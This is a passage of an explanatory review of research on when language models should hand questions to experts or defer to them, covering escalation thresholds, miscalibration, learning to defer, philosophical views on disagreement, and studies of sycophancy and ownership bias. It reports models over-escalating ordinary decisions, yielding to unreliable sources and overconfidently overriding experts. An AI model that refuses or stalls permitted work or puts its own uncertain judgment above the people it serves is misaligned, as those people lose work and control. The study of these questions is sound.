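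Purely numerical tasks were then used to locate the failure. Six of the seven models read the expert's accuracy from the prompt correctly every time, and all seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to choose the better action from the stated accuracies and cost, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, and always giving the same response would have scored 50%. When they were given both expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. The models seem to have trouble calculating the value of consulting, h − c (the expert's accuracy minus the cost), before comparing it with their own accuracy, p. They ran with reasoning switched off, which left them no room to do the subtraction.

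In a test of three of the models on science questions, putting a table of expected scores in the prompt reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points, while unrelated text of the same length reduced it much less. Wording also affected how often models asked the expert. When asking carried no penalty, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of the seven models ask more, by up to 23.0 points.

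The failure is common but not universal. A wider test gave 46 models from nine developers, from small open-weight models to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the option of asking an expert who was right 80% of the time, at six waiting charges. At the highest charge, 28 models asked the expert on clearly more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those asked on clearly more than half. The other 18 came closer to the rule. Some models answered only 100 questions at each charge and the response format varied, so the test is better for showing how widespread the problem is than for ranking models.

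Training can reduce the points models lose by choosing the worse option. You et al. fine-tuned (further trained) three models on examples of the choice between answering and handing over, using the models' measured confidence to set the target decisions. On new questions, regret, the number of points lost per question compared with the better option, fell from between 0.100 and 0.129 to between 0.016 and 0.041.

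But the trained models were less consistent across offers of equal value that differed in price and accuracy. An 80% accurate expert who is free and a 95% accurate expert who costs 0.15 points are both worth 0.80, so a model should treat them alike. Among groups of three equivalent offers, the share in which a model's decisions differed rose from 0.05–0.10 before training to 0.11–0.31 after it. Some of the earlier consistency did not reflect good judgment, since a model that hardly reacts to price or accuracy will treat equivalent offers alike by default.

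### How sure is sure enough to act

The Delegate Game and the consultation task both specify how much a wrong answer matters. In real work, the model often isn't told this and has to act on an assumption, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured.

They start from two costs. Passing a decision to a human costs L, the human's time, and acting on a wrong prediction costs W, which is larger. Acting correctly costs nothing. If the model has a chance p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × W on average. It should therefore escalate when L is less than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to

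p < 1 − L/W.

This is the rule h − p > c with h set to 1 and c equal to L/W. When an error costs four times as much as escalating, the formula gives the 75% threshold mentioned earlier. With a fallible human the threshold is h − L/W, because escalating can also lead to an error. If the human is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops from 75% to 65% at the same cost ratio.

Miscalibration shifts the threshold at which a model acts. A model that is overconfident by 10 points and is meant to act only when its chance of being right is above 75% will act whenever its true chance is above 65%. At a true chance of 70%, acting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4L = 1.2L, compared with L for escalating.

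DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The language model made its prediction and then decided whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy, fitted a straight line, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

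The prompt did not mention costs, so each threshold reflects the model's default. The last column converts each threshold into a cost ratio using the formula above.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, relative to escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
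| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right, which no ratio of costs justifies. The other thresholds could each be right for some job. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would go from treating an error as eleven times as costly as a consultation to treating it as twice as costly. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model is less cautious, so size does not predict caution. The thresholds are approximate because some of the curves go up and down rather than falling steadily.

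The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Confidence and caution were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy but also one of the two implicit thresholds above 100%.

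Telling models the costs helps, but mostly when they can also reason. The next test varied whether models were told that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and whether they could reason before deciding. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the 75% rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
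| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped alone, but combining them produced a large improvement. The exact figures are uncertain because the conditions with more reasoning used 50 cases each instead of 250. This fits the numerical tests by You and colleagues, in which models could read the numbers but not combine them without reasoning.

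DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example shows how to multiply the error rate (100% minus the accuracy given in the prompt) by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The training covered hotels, loans and toxic comments, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as escalating. On new cases the model made the right decision essentially every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training.

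Without the accuracy figure, the trained model was right on about 84% of decisions. Fine-tuning had taught it to follow the same steps and do the arithmetic correctly, but not to estimate the accuracy. It made up a figure instead, usually between 75% and 85%, which tended to be too high. This often didn't change the decision. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold for answering is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation. When an error cost four times as much, the threshold was 75%, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

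### Doubt that lands on the wrong questions

If models act on confidence, a developer might improve delegation by adding a better confidence signal to the model's reasoning. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested how models respond to such a signal. They gave a reasoning model a question and a search or retrieval tool, and stopped it just before it finished thinking. They then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to its reasoning and let it continue. Everything before the added sentence was identical in both cases, so any difference in what the model did next came from that sentence.

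One question was whether Gandhi had watched the television show *Bonanza*. The model had already worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959. After the sentence expressing doubt, it called the search tool to check the dates.

The 18 experiments tested nine open-weight models on two sets of questions each. In all of them, doubt led to more tool use than confidence did, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

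The inserted sentence was the same for every question, so it contained no information about which answers were wrong. A model with some knowledge of its ability could still respond selectively, accepting the doubt on questions it was likely to get wrong and dismissing it on the others. To check for this, Saxena and Upadhyay first had each model answer every question without a tool. They counted a change of decision as well targeted if the model switched to using the tool on a question it had got wrong without it, or to answering unaided on a question it had got right.

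A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted. The fair comparison is with random changes, which would rarely score 50%. For example, if a model answers 100 questions itself, gets 70 right and then sends 20 random ones to the tool, only about 6 of the 20 will be questions it needed help with. After this kind of correction, the median advantage over random changes was 2 points. Individual results ranged from 18.8 points better than random, for Qwen3-4B on one set, to 7.9 points worse, for a small Gemma model on the same set.

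Without an inserted sentence, the models' decisions were slightly better targeted. In 17 of the 18 experiments, they used the tool more often on questions they had got wrong alone than on those they had got right. The median gap was 5.6 points, so the decisions reflected a little self-knowledge.

Attributing the doubt to an expert generally did not increase its effect. In 16 of the 18 experiments, the sentence about confidence in the answer had at least as large an effect when written in the model's own voice as when it described an expert's confidence or lack of it.

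As a control, Saxena and Upadhyay replaced the tool with an expert who was free (c = 0) and, according to the prompt, would return a correct answer (h = 1), so a model couldn't lose by asking. The open-weight models still answered between 19% and 96% of the questions themselves. They had got between 11% and 45% of those questions wrong when answering alone. They kept the most questions on the set whose prompts included the relevant passages, which may have made help seem unnecessary.

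This is the opposite of the error You and colleagues found, where models paid for advice that was bound to cost more than it was worth. Models that give too little weight to the value of the alternative would be expected to make both errors, but this shared explanation is only plausible because the tasks and models differ.

### Leaving the choice to an outside rule

In all of these experiments, the model that answers also decides who should answer. A separate program can decide instead, as in the trivia test by You and colleagues mentioned earlier, where an outside rule beat the models' own choices by 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. The expert in that test was a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had answered 64% of trial questions correctly. The rule compared the smaller model's corrected confidence with 0.64 minus the penalty for asking. The answers were the same whether the model or the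 rule chose, so the whole gain came from better choices about who should answer.

A rule based on each model's average accuracy did just as well, since replacing that average with question-level confidence changed the score by between −0.011 and 0.000 points. Most of the gain was probably available without judging questions individually. The penalty for a long wait was as high as 1.5 points, which is more than any question is worth. When asking was certain to lose at least half a point, Gemma-4-E4B still asked on 90.3% of questions and Phi-4-mini on 72.0%. Never asking in those cases improves the score a great deal.

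Question-level confidence can also change a decision only if it falls above the threshold on some questions and below it on others. Waiting charges of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 gave thresholds of 0.64, 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. Gemma-4-E4B's confidence after correction was 0.516 for every question, so the two rules couldn't lead to different decisions for that model. Because the outside rule gave the expert the same 64% on every question, it couldn't have identified topics on which Qwen3-32B was unusually strong or weak.

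Learning to defer trains a component called the rejector to predict which kinds of case an expert handles better than the classifier. The rejector learns this from cases with a known right answer and a record of what the expert said. The name comes from a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel on improving fairness and accuracy by letting a classifier pass cases to someone else. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis.

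Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each get 900 of 1,000 scans right, and both miss the same 40. Each then gets 60 scans right that the other misses, so a rejector that always chose correctly between them would raise the total from 900 to 960. Only those 120 scans help it learn whom to choose, because the choice makes no difference on the other 880. A rejector therefore needs many graded cases from the expert.

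Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, doubt that this approach suits large language models, because a customer can't retrain a trillion-parameter model for each expert. They think it makes more sense to choose the human to fit the model. A customer could still train a small, separate rejector without changing the model, but training it would require the same graded record.

Their own system uses a simpler rule, applied from outside the model. It sends the questions with the longest reasoning to a human, because reasoning models tend to produce longer reasoning on questions that are hard for them. On 500 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, sending 7.5% to the human reduced Qwen3 235B's error rate on the rest from about 3% to about 1%. Sending 20% raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the rest from 94% to 97%. The rule did not improve the accuracy of OpenAI's o3,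 so the length of o3's reasoning did not help predict its errors.

Zellinger and Thomson assume that the human answers every question perfectly. A rough calculation from the published figures shows how much that assumption matters. Qwen3 235B got 14 of the 500 problems wrong. The rule deferred about 38 problems to the human, and the model's 1% error rate on the rest amounts to about 5 errors. The model had therefore got about 9 of the 38 deferred problems wrong and about 29, or 76%, right. A human has to get more than 76% of those particular problems right to improve on the model. A perfect human would remove about 9 errors, while one who is right on 90% of the deferred problems would make about 4 errors, a net reduction of about 5.

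The calculation rests on a handful of errors, but it illustrates Zellinger and Thomson's point that the error rate that matters is the expert's rate on questions that are difficult for the model, not their overall rate. An expert chosen for a good general record may be no better than the model on the few cases they receive.

### Who plays the expert

None of the experiments described so far includes a human expert who answers the questions a model hands over.

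| Study | Who receives the question | How reliable that party is |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | An invented teammate | A record of 50 answers, in the prompt |
| You and colleagues, exam questions | An expert who exists only in the prompt | 60%, 80% or 95%, in the prompt |
| You and colleagues, trivia | Another language model | 64% on trial questions, in the prompt |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | The person whose decision the model predicts | Right by definition |
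| Saxena and Upadhyay | A search or retrieval tool, or a perfect expert | Not stated for the tool, perfect for the expert |
| Zellinger and Thomson | A human who takes no part | Perfect by assumption |

The experiments are limited as tests of comparative judgement, the estimate of whether the model or a given human is more likely to be right on a question. The main limit is that every row uses one number to describe the other party on all the questions, or no number at all. A model can therefore do as well as possible by estimating p for each question and comparing it with a constant, without working out which kinds of question the expert is strong or weak on. The models' failures are still informative, because a model that doesn't respond to a stated accuracy of 95% is unlikely to make good use of its own uncertain estimate for a real doctor. Success is weaker evidence of comparative judgement.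 For example, the fine-tuned model that made nearly perfect escalation decisions had p in its prompt and h fixed at 1.

Models might also treat a real person differently from an invented one, since a label such as "human" or "algorithm" can change which party they bet on. The size and direction of that effect are unknown when models choose whether to hand over a question.

Medicine is the obvious place to look for experiments with real experts, because hospitals keep records of doctors' decisions and errors are costly. Work on deferral there began with specialized classifiers. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks to pass uncertain diagnoses to human experts. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, their method passed on 36% of patients, while learning to defer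 without a measure of uncertainty passed on 69%. Both reached the same F1 score, 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the system finds.)

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) comes closer to a real comparison with experts. It uses Collab-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays read by human experts, and describes itself as the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images with expert readings. Its new method, which can give the expert guidance from the AI along with the case, beat a baseline accuracy of 92.3%. The established two-stage method, which fixes the classifier before training the rejector, did worse, particularly on the X-rays with real readings. Methods that perform well with simulated experts may therefore be less effective with real ones, though the dataset is only of moderate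 size. The system is a purpose-built image classifier, and a separately trained component decides when to defer.

Language models also play other roles in this literature. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small text classifier decides which clinical notes to pass to an "expert", which is a model from the GPT-5 family. For one of its tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 produced the reference answers, and human experts checked 5% of them. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes a language model that classifies medical reports and passes the uncertain ones to humans, with guidance, but Zellinger and Thomson count it among the systems that treat the human expert as infallible.

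Studies involving practicing clinicians tend to let humans make the decision or to compare models with humans without any handover. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a trade-press report, describes a South Korean study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest images and chose whether to accept a language model's advice. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports a test on 200 cases in which models could answer "I don't know", with human performance as the baseline. Several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. The models could decline a case, but they could not send it to a radiologist and have the radiologist's answer count.

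A short search found no experiments in which a language model decides which cases to hand to real clinicians and the clinicians' answers are scored, though less prominent studies may exist. The Collab-CXR dataset could support a first attempt. Researchers could show a language model each X-ray, tell it something about the expert who read it, and ask it to keep the case or hand it over. They could then score the decision against the reading that expert gave. The baseline should be a rule that uses only the model's and the expert's average accuracies, since that was enough to match question-level confidence in the trivia task.

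## When the model and the expert disagree

In the experiments on handing over, the model chooses before it knows what the expert would answer. In practice both have often answered already. A doctor has prescribed one drug and the model recommends another, or a lawyer and the model read the same clause in opposite ways. Consulting the expert costs nothing more at that point, so the cost c drops out of the rule h − p > c. A model could defend its own answer like this:

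1. I am more likely to be right than this expert on this question.
2. My belief in premise 1 does not come from the same fault that would make my answer wrong.
3. The expert holds no evidence that I lack.

Therefore, people should prefer my answer to the expert's.

The model needs the other two premises because it has only an estimate of premise 1, and that estimate can be wrong in ways it can't detect. If premise 1 were certain, with every relevant fact counted, it would be enough on its own. The earlier findings give little reason to trust the estimate. Models tend to overstate p on hard questions, and they rarely have more than a title or a short record from which to estimate h. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, even the best models only weakly separated the questions they could answer from the ones they couldn't. The best support for premise 1 is a graded record of the model and the expert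 on the same type of question.

### What a disagreement does to the odds

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the model and the expert make their errors independently. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance | If p = 0.9, h = 0.8 | If p = 0.75, h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | ph | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Only the model right | p(1 − h) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Only the expert right | h(1 − p) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
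| Both wrong | (1 − p)(1 − h) | 0.02 | 0.05 |

When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer. They therefore disagree only in the two middle rows, and the model's chance of being right given that they disagree is

q = p(1 − h) ÷ (p(1 − h) + h(1 − p)).

With p = 0.9 and h = 0.8, q is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69. The model is still more likely to be right than the expert, but its confidence should fall from 90% to about 69% when this expert disagrees.

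Now suppose the model estimates p at 0.9 when its true reliability on such questions is 0.75. Then q is really 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.43, so the expert is more likely to be right. Overconfidence of 15 points is enough to reverse the conclusion here, and models can be overconfident by much more than that on hard questions.

Models and experts rarely make independent errors, because they learn from many of the same books. When their errors overlap, the better party is right in a larger fraction of their disagreements. Over 100 questions, a model with p = 0.9 makes 10 errors and an expert with h = 0.8 makes 20. If they share 8 of those errors, only the model is right 12 times and only the expert is right twice, so the model is right in 12 of 14 disagreements, or 86%. But if the model's true reliability is 0.75, it makes 25 errors, and if it shares 15 of them with the expert, it is right in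 only 5 of 15 disagreements, or 33%. A model that is mistaken about which party is better will therefore pick the wrong answer in a larger fraction of disagreements when their errors overlap.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the model and the expert can disagree and both be wrong, so finding a flaw in the expert's diagnosis doesn't show that the model's is right.

### Why claims to beat the expert collect the model's errors

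A hypothetical model answers 75% of every kind of question correctly but can't estimate its accuracy precisely. It puts its chance of being right at 65% on a third of the questions, 75% on another third and 85% on the rest. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so by the usual measure it isn't overconfident. The expert is right 80% of the time. The model rates itself above the expert only on the questions where its estimate is 85%, and that rating is always mistaken.

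Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. If a model's true reliability also varied from question to question, some of its claims to be more reliable than the expert would be correct, but errors in its confidence estimates would still lead it to make false ones. A small average error in confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is right when it claims an advantage.

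The model is also more likely to be wrong when the expert disagrees with it. In the example with p = 0.9 and h = 0.8, they disagree on 26 questions in 100, and those 26 include 8 of the model's 10 errors. The model's error rate is 31% where they disagree, compared with 10% overall. If the expert were right 95% of the time, the model would be wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

Premise 2 concerns a more specific problem, in which one fault produces both the wrong answer and the confidence in it. For example, a model's training data might end before regulators issue a warning about a drug. If all of that data supports the drug, the model will recommend it with confidence and judge a doctor who refuses to prescribe it to be ill-informed. The same gap in its knowledge makes its answer wrong, its value for p too high and its value for h too low. Asking the model to check its answer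 won't help much, because it will check against the same data. Yax and colleagues found something similar in small models, whose estimates on unfamiliar medical topics were high even where they reliably chose the same wrong option.

Models' extra confidence in answers presented as their own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias, also threatens premise 2. The bias was largest where it does most harm, for one large group of wrong answers. The models gave these answers almost no confidence when they were presented as a user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own. Each question had four options, only one of them right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. It added up to 135% to 243% when the options came from a user, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own replies.

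Most of these results come from open-weight models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. Its confidence in answers labelled as its own was higher by 8 points when the researchers measured it by the probability of "true", 11 points when the model gave a percentage and 22 points when it chose a phrase. The size of the bias depends on the task, and on school mathematics problems it nearly disappeared for two of the larger open-weight models. The researchers assigned the answers, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the results show how the label "mine" affects confidence, which is not quite the same as how strongly a model defends an answer it reached itself.

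Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. This removes the effect of labeling the answer as the model's own, but can't fill a gap in the model's knowledge. To support premise 2, a model needs evidence that the suspected fault could not have produced, such as its graded results on similar cases, a source published after its training, or a calculation the expert can repeat.

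### What philosophers say about disagreement

Philosophers have debated a human version of this problem since the 2000s. They usually start with epistemic peers, two people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly, and each works out the share in their head. One gets 43 dollars and the other gets 45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

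His reason is a principle he calls independence, which says that someone deciding how much weight to give another person's opinion should set aside the reasoning that led to their own. Otherwise the friend who got 43 could argue that because the answer is 43 and the other friend said 45, the other friend must have made a mistake. Anyone in any disagreement could argue this way, including the person who is wrong. Premise 2 applies the same idea to a model's estimate of its own reliability.

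Adam Elga's equal weight view turns this into a rule. Before working on the question, each person estimates how likely they would be to be right if the two disagreed. If they then disagree, that estimate should be their confidence in their own answer. For peers it is 50%. When one is more reliable than the other on a yes-or-no question, it is q in the formula above, so under Elga's rule a model should trust an expert more than itself whenever h is higher than p.

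Elga supports the rule with a case in which two people judge a long series of contests and never learn the results. If each could count every disagreement as a likely mistake by the other, each would gradually conclude that they were the better judge, which Elga finds absurd. A model that lowered its estimate of h each time a doctor disagreed with it would make the same mistake.

One objection to splitting the difference is that some opinions are too strange to deserve any weight. If the friend at the restaurant says each share is 450 dollars, more than the whole bill, nobody should move toward that answer. Christensen replies that this case doesn't break the principle, because an absurd answer suggests the friend is joking or unwell, and each person can rule that out more easily for themselves than for somebody else. A model has less of this advantage, since it can't easily rule out a fault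 in its own training.

Another objection is that the equal weight view would leave people with no firm opinions on ethics or politics, where intelligent people disagree. Elga answers that opponents on such issues usually disagree about many related matters too, so neither side regards the other as a peer. This reasoning could be dangerous if a model applied it. A model that disagrees with an expert on ten related questions might dismiss the expert on the eleventh, although nobody has established who was right about the first ten. Past disagreements should count only if the answers have been graded.

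Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it ignores how well each person reasoned. In his early work, he argued that if two people have the same evidence and only one assesses it correctly, that person need not change their view at all, since the other's opinion results from a mistake. He later took a more moderate position, the total evidence view, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and a peer's disagreement. He also points out that two people who both reasoned badly don't become reasonable by averaging their conclusions. Christensen's side can accept this, since a person may respond correctly to a disagreement even if their original judgment was bad.

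Defenders of equal weight reply to Kelly that a person who reasoned badly usually feels just as sure as one who reasoned well, so both sides will think they are following the advice to "keep your view if you reasoned well." Kelly answers that people do sometimes recognize what their evidence supports, and that other people's failure to do so doesn't take that ability away.

For a model, the dispute is partly practical, because a developer has to choose how the model will behave across thousands of disagreements. A model instructed to hold firm whenever its reasoning is sound would also hold firm when its reasoning only looked sound to it. Kelly's view is most useful where somebody else can check the reasoning. If the model shows that a dose is ten times too high because of a misplaced decimal point, the doctor can redo the calculation, and after that neither party's past reliability matters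 much. But when the model can say only that a diagnosis seems more likely, there is little to go on except how reliable each party has been.

### What the expert may have seen

In all three philosophers' central cases, both people have the same evidence. Under premise 3, the expert has no extra evidence, but this is often false when the model works from documents.

Suppose a model reads the notes and blood results of a patient with abdominal pain and estimates a 30% chance of appendicitis, and that this is exactly right for patients with such notes. The doctor has also examined the patient and felt the abdominal muscles tense under her hand, a sign called guarding, but the notes say only "abdomen tender". Suppose also, for illustration, that 80% of patients with appendicitis have this sign and 20% of the others do.

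Of 100 patients with these notes, 30 have appendicitis. Guarding is present in 24 of those 30 and in 14 of the other 70, so 24 of the 38 patients with guarding, or 63%, have appendicitis. The model has read the notes perfectly and its confidence is calibrated, but it has only the notes, so it answers that the patient probably doesn't have appendicitis. The doctor has also found guarding and concludes that the patient probably does. The model might beat the doctor if both saw only the notes, but here the doctor's answer is better because it takes the guarding into account.

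The model could have learned from the disagreement alone. If the doctor diagnoses appendicitis in such patients only when she finds guarding, her diagnosis is as informative as the sign, and it should raise the model's estimate from 30% to 63% before she explains anything. A model that treats her opinion as a worse reading of the same notes ignores this information. Comparisons of models and doctors on written cases also leave it out, because they measure how reliable doctors are when they cannot examine the patient.

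The model can also have evidence the doctor lacks. It may have read 400 pages of old records and found a surgeon's report from 2009 that says this patient's appendix was removed. The doctor didn't have time to read that far. In that case the guarding must have another cause, and the model is right.

In both versions, the model and the expert do better to tell each other what they know than to compare p with h. Elga similarly suggests asking what an adviser who lacks one of your facts would think if they knew it. A doctor who suspects that the model interprets findings better than she does can tell it about the guarding and ask again. But some private evidence is hard to put into words. An experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks seriously ill without being able to say how she knows, so the model has only her verdict and her record with such verdicts to go on.

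A model can rarely confirm premise 3 on its own, because an examination may have taken place even if the notes don't mention it. If the expert has met the patient, visited the site or interviewed the client, it is safer for the model to assume premise 3 is false until it has asked.

### How models react when someone disagrees

Experiments on disagreement nearly always use invented advisers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled of them in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers measured its confidence from its token probabilities. It then received advice from a fictitious second language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the trials, the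 researchers hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

Most of the results come from one open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B. It changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice opposed its answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Even when the advice was blank, seeing its own answer left its confidence about 21 points too high. In a control task on even and odd numbers, the researchers displayed a wrong first answer and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

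The formula for q also gives the ideal response to opposing advice. A model that is 90% sure and gets opposing advice from an adviser with 80% accuracy should fall to 69%, a drop of 21 points. When Gemma wasn't shown its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would take it from 90% to about 36%, and it would switch to the adviser's answer. Advice that agreed with Gemma raised its confidence by only slightly more than the ideal amount.

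Gemma yielded even to an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched more often than not after this adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. When Gemma could see its answer, its final confidence after opposing advice was about 9 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when it couldn't. Gemma's attachment to its visible answer partly canceled out its overreaction to criticism, so the smaller error isn't evidence that it weighed the advice well. GPT-4o showed both biases too.

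Newer models differ in how easily they change their answers when challenged. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on exam questions. They added a claim that a wrong answer was right and varied the source of the claim. The models accepted the claim more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When a user and a seemingly reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that the models treated the claim as evidence more than they tried to please the user.

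In this test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and the other half were wrong answers to questions it had got right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users, and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from credible sources, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Sonnet therefore accepted nearly everything a credible source told it, including wrong answers, while Opus rejected many corrections it needed. Shapira and colleagues also found that prompts meant to make models less agreeable to users made them less responsive to reliable sources. A developer who trains a model to resist mistaken users may therefore also make it more stubborn with experts who are right.

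The label "expert" can sway language models even when the experts are no more accurate than other sources. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with unanimous answers attributed to friends, experts or other language models. The answers were right half the time, regardless of the source. When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for nine language models. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the models rarely changed their own answers, but on the reading questions 91% of the changes were to the expert's answer.

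Bajaj and Tiganj describe following experts who were wrong as harmful, and it did lower accuracy in this experiment. But a model couldn't have known they were wrong. If each expert were right 80% of the time and erred independently, nine experts agreeing would give odds of more than 200,000 to 1 in favor of their answer. The models were right about 90% of the time by themselves, which gives odds of only 9 to 1. Under those assumptions, they should almost always have followed nine experts. The result is better evidence that the label matters than that models trust experts too much.

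Models can also recognize that new information counts against an answer and keep the answer anyway. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of conclusions that later information can weaken, reports that GPT-5.1 correctly changed a "yes" to a "no" only 3.5% of the time. Several models correctly described an update as weakening the conclusion and still answered "yes" in the same turn. The contrast with Gemma's overreaction suggests that models respond differently to someone else's verdict than to a fact they have to reason from, though the tasks and models differ too much to be sure. A model might therefore give in to a doctor who says "you're wrong" yet fail to use the doctor's private evidence, such as the examination finding that shows why.

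Arguing for a position seems to strengthen a model's confidence in it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three rounds, every model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. Two opponents' chances must add up to 100%, so the average should have been 50%, about 33 points below the final figure. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with estimates of at least 75%.

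When models debated identical copies of themselves, their confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Models told that their chance was exactly 50% still ended at 57.1%. Prompting models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 points. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who won, because their AI judges disagreed, but the models were overconfident whoever won. Debaters may exaggerate because they were assigned a side, so the effect could be weaker in a consultation. Still, a model that has just defended its diagnosis at length is probably a poor judge of whether it has won the argument.

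### Compromise when one party knows more

Groups of models sometimes fail to defer to a member who clearly knows more. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One model received the official reasoning behind the correct ranking, which made it the expert. The teams' errors were 78.7% larger than the expert's when the teams were not told who the expert was, and 81.8% larger when they were. The difference between the two figures is well within chance.

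Another task tested how teams use private evidence by having them choose a student president when the information everyone shared pointed to the wrong candidate. When one agent held all the missing facts, the team's error was 98.7% larger than that agent's own. Telling the team which agent held them reduced the gap to 73.5%, so teams still made much less use of that agent's knowledge than the agent did.

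Pappu and colleagues analyzed the discussions using the preemption view of the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, which holds that a layperson who recognizes a genuine authority should replace their own judgment with the authority's, rather than treat it as more evidence to weigh. Teams did better when members deferred to the expert and worse when they proposed a middle position. In one discussion, the expert explained that spacesuits already control temperature and refused to move a heating unit up the list. Another agent then proposed moving it halfway up. The equal weight view recommends this kind of compromise between peers, but these agents knew they weren't peers.

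These tasks used older, smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the evidence from stronger models is more favorable. When researchers told teams of stronger models which member was likely to be best on each question, the teams beat their best single member on four of five sets of academic questions, for example by 60% to 52% on obscure factual questions, and trailed it by half a point on the fifth. The paper's headline 41.1% loss is for teams that did not know who the expert was, compared with an ideal team that would be right whenever any member was. Strong models can therefore benefit from knowing who is better, although they still fall short of that ideal. All the experts in this study were models, so the results don't show whether a model would compromise with a human expert in the same way.

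### Being right and being entitled to act

Even if all three premises hold and the model is more likely to be right than the expert, we need further premises to conclude that it is allowed to act on its answer against the expert's decision.

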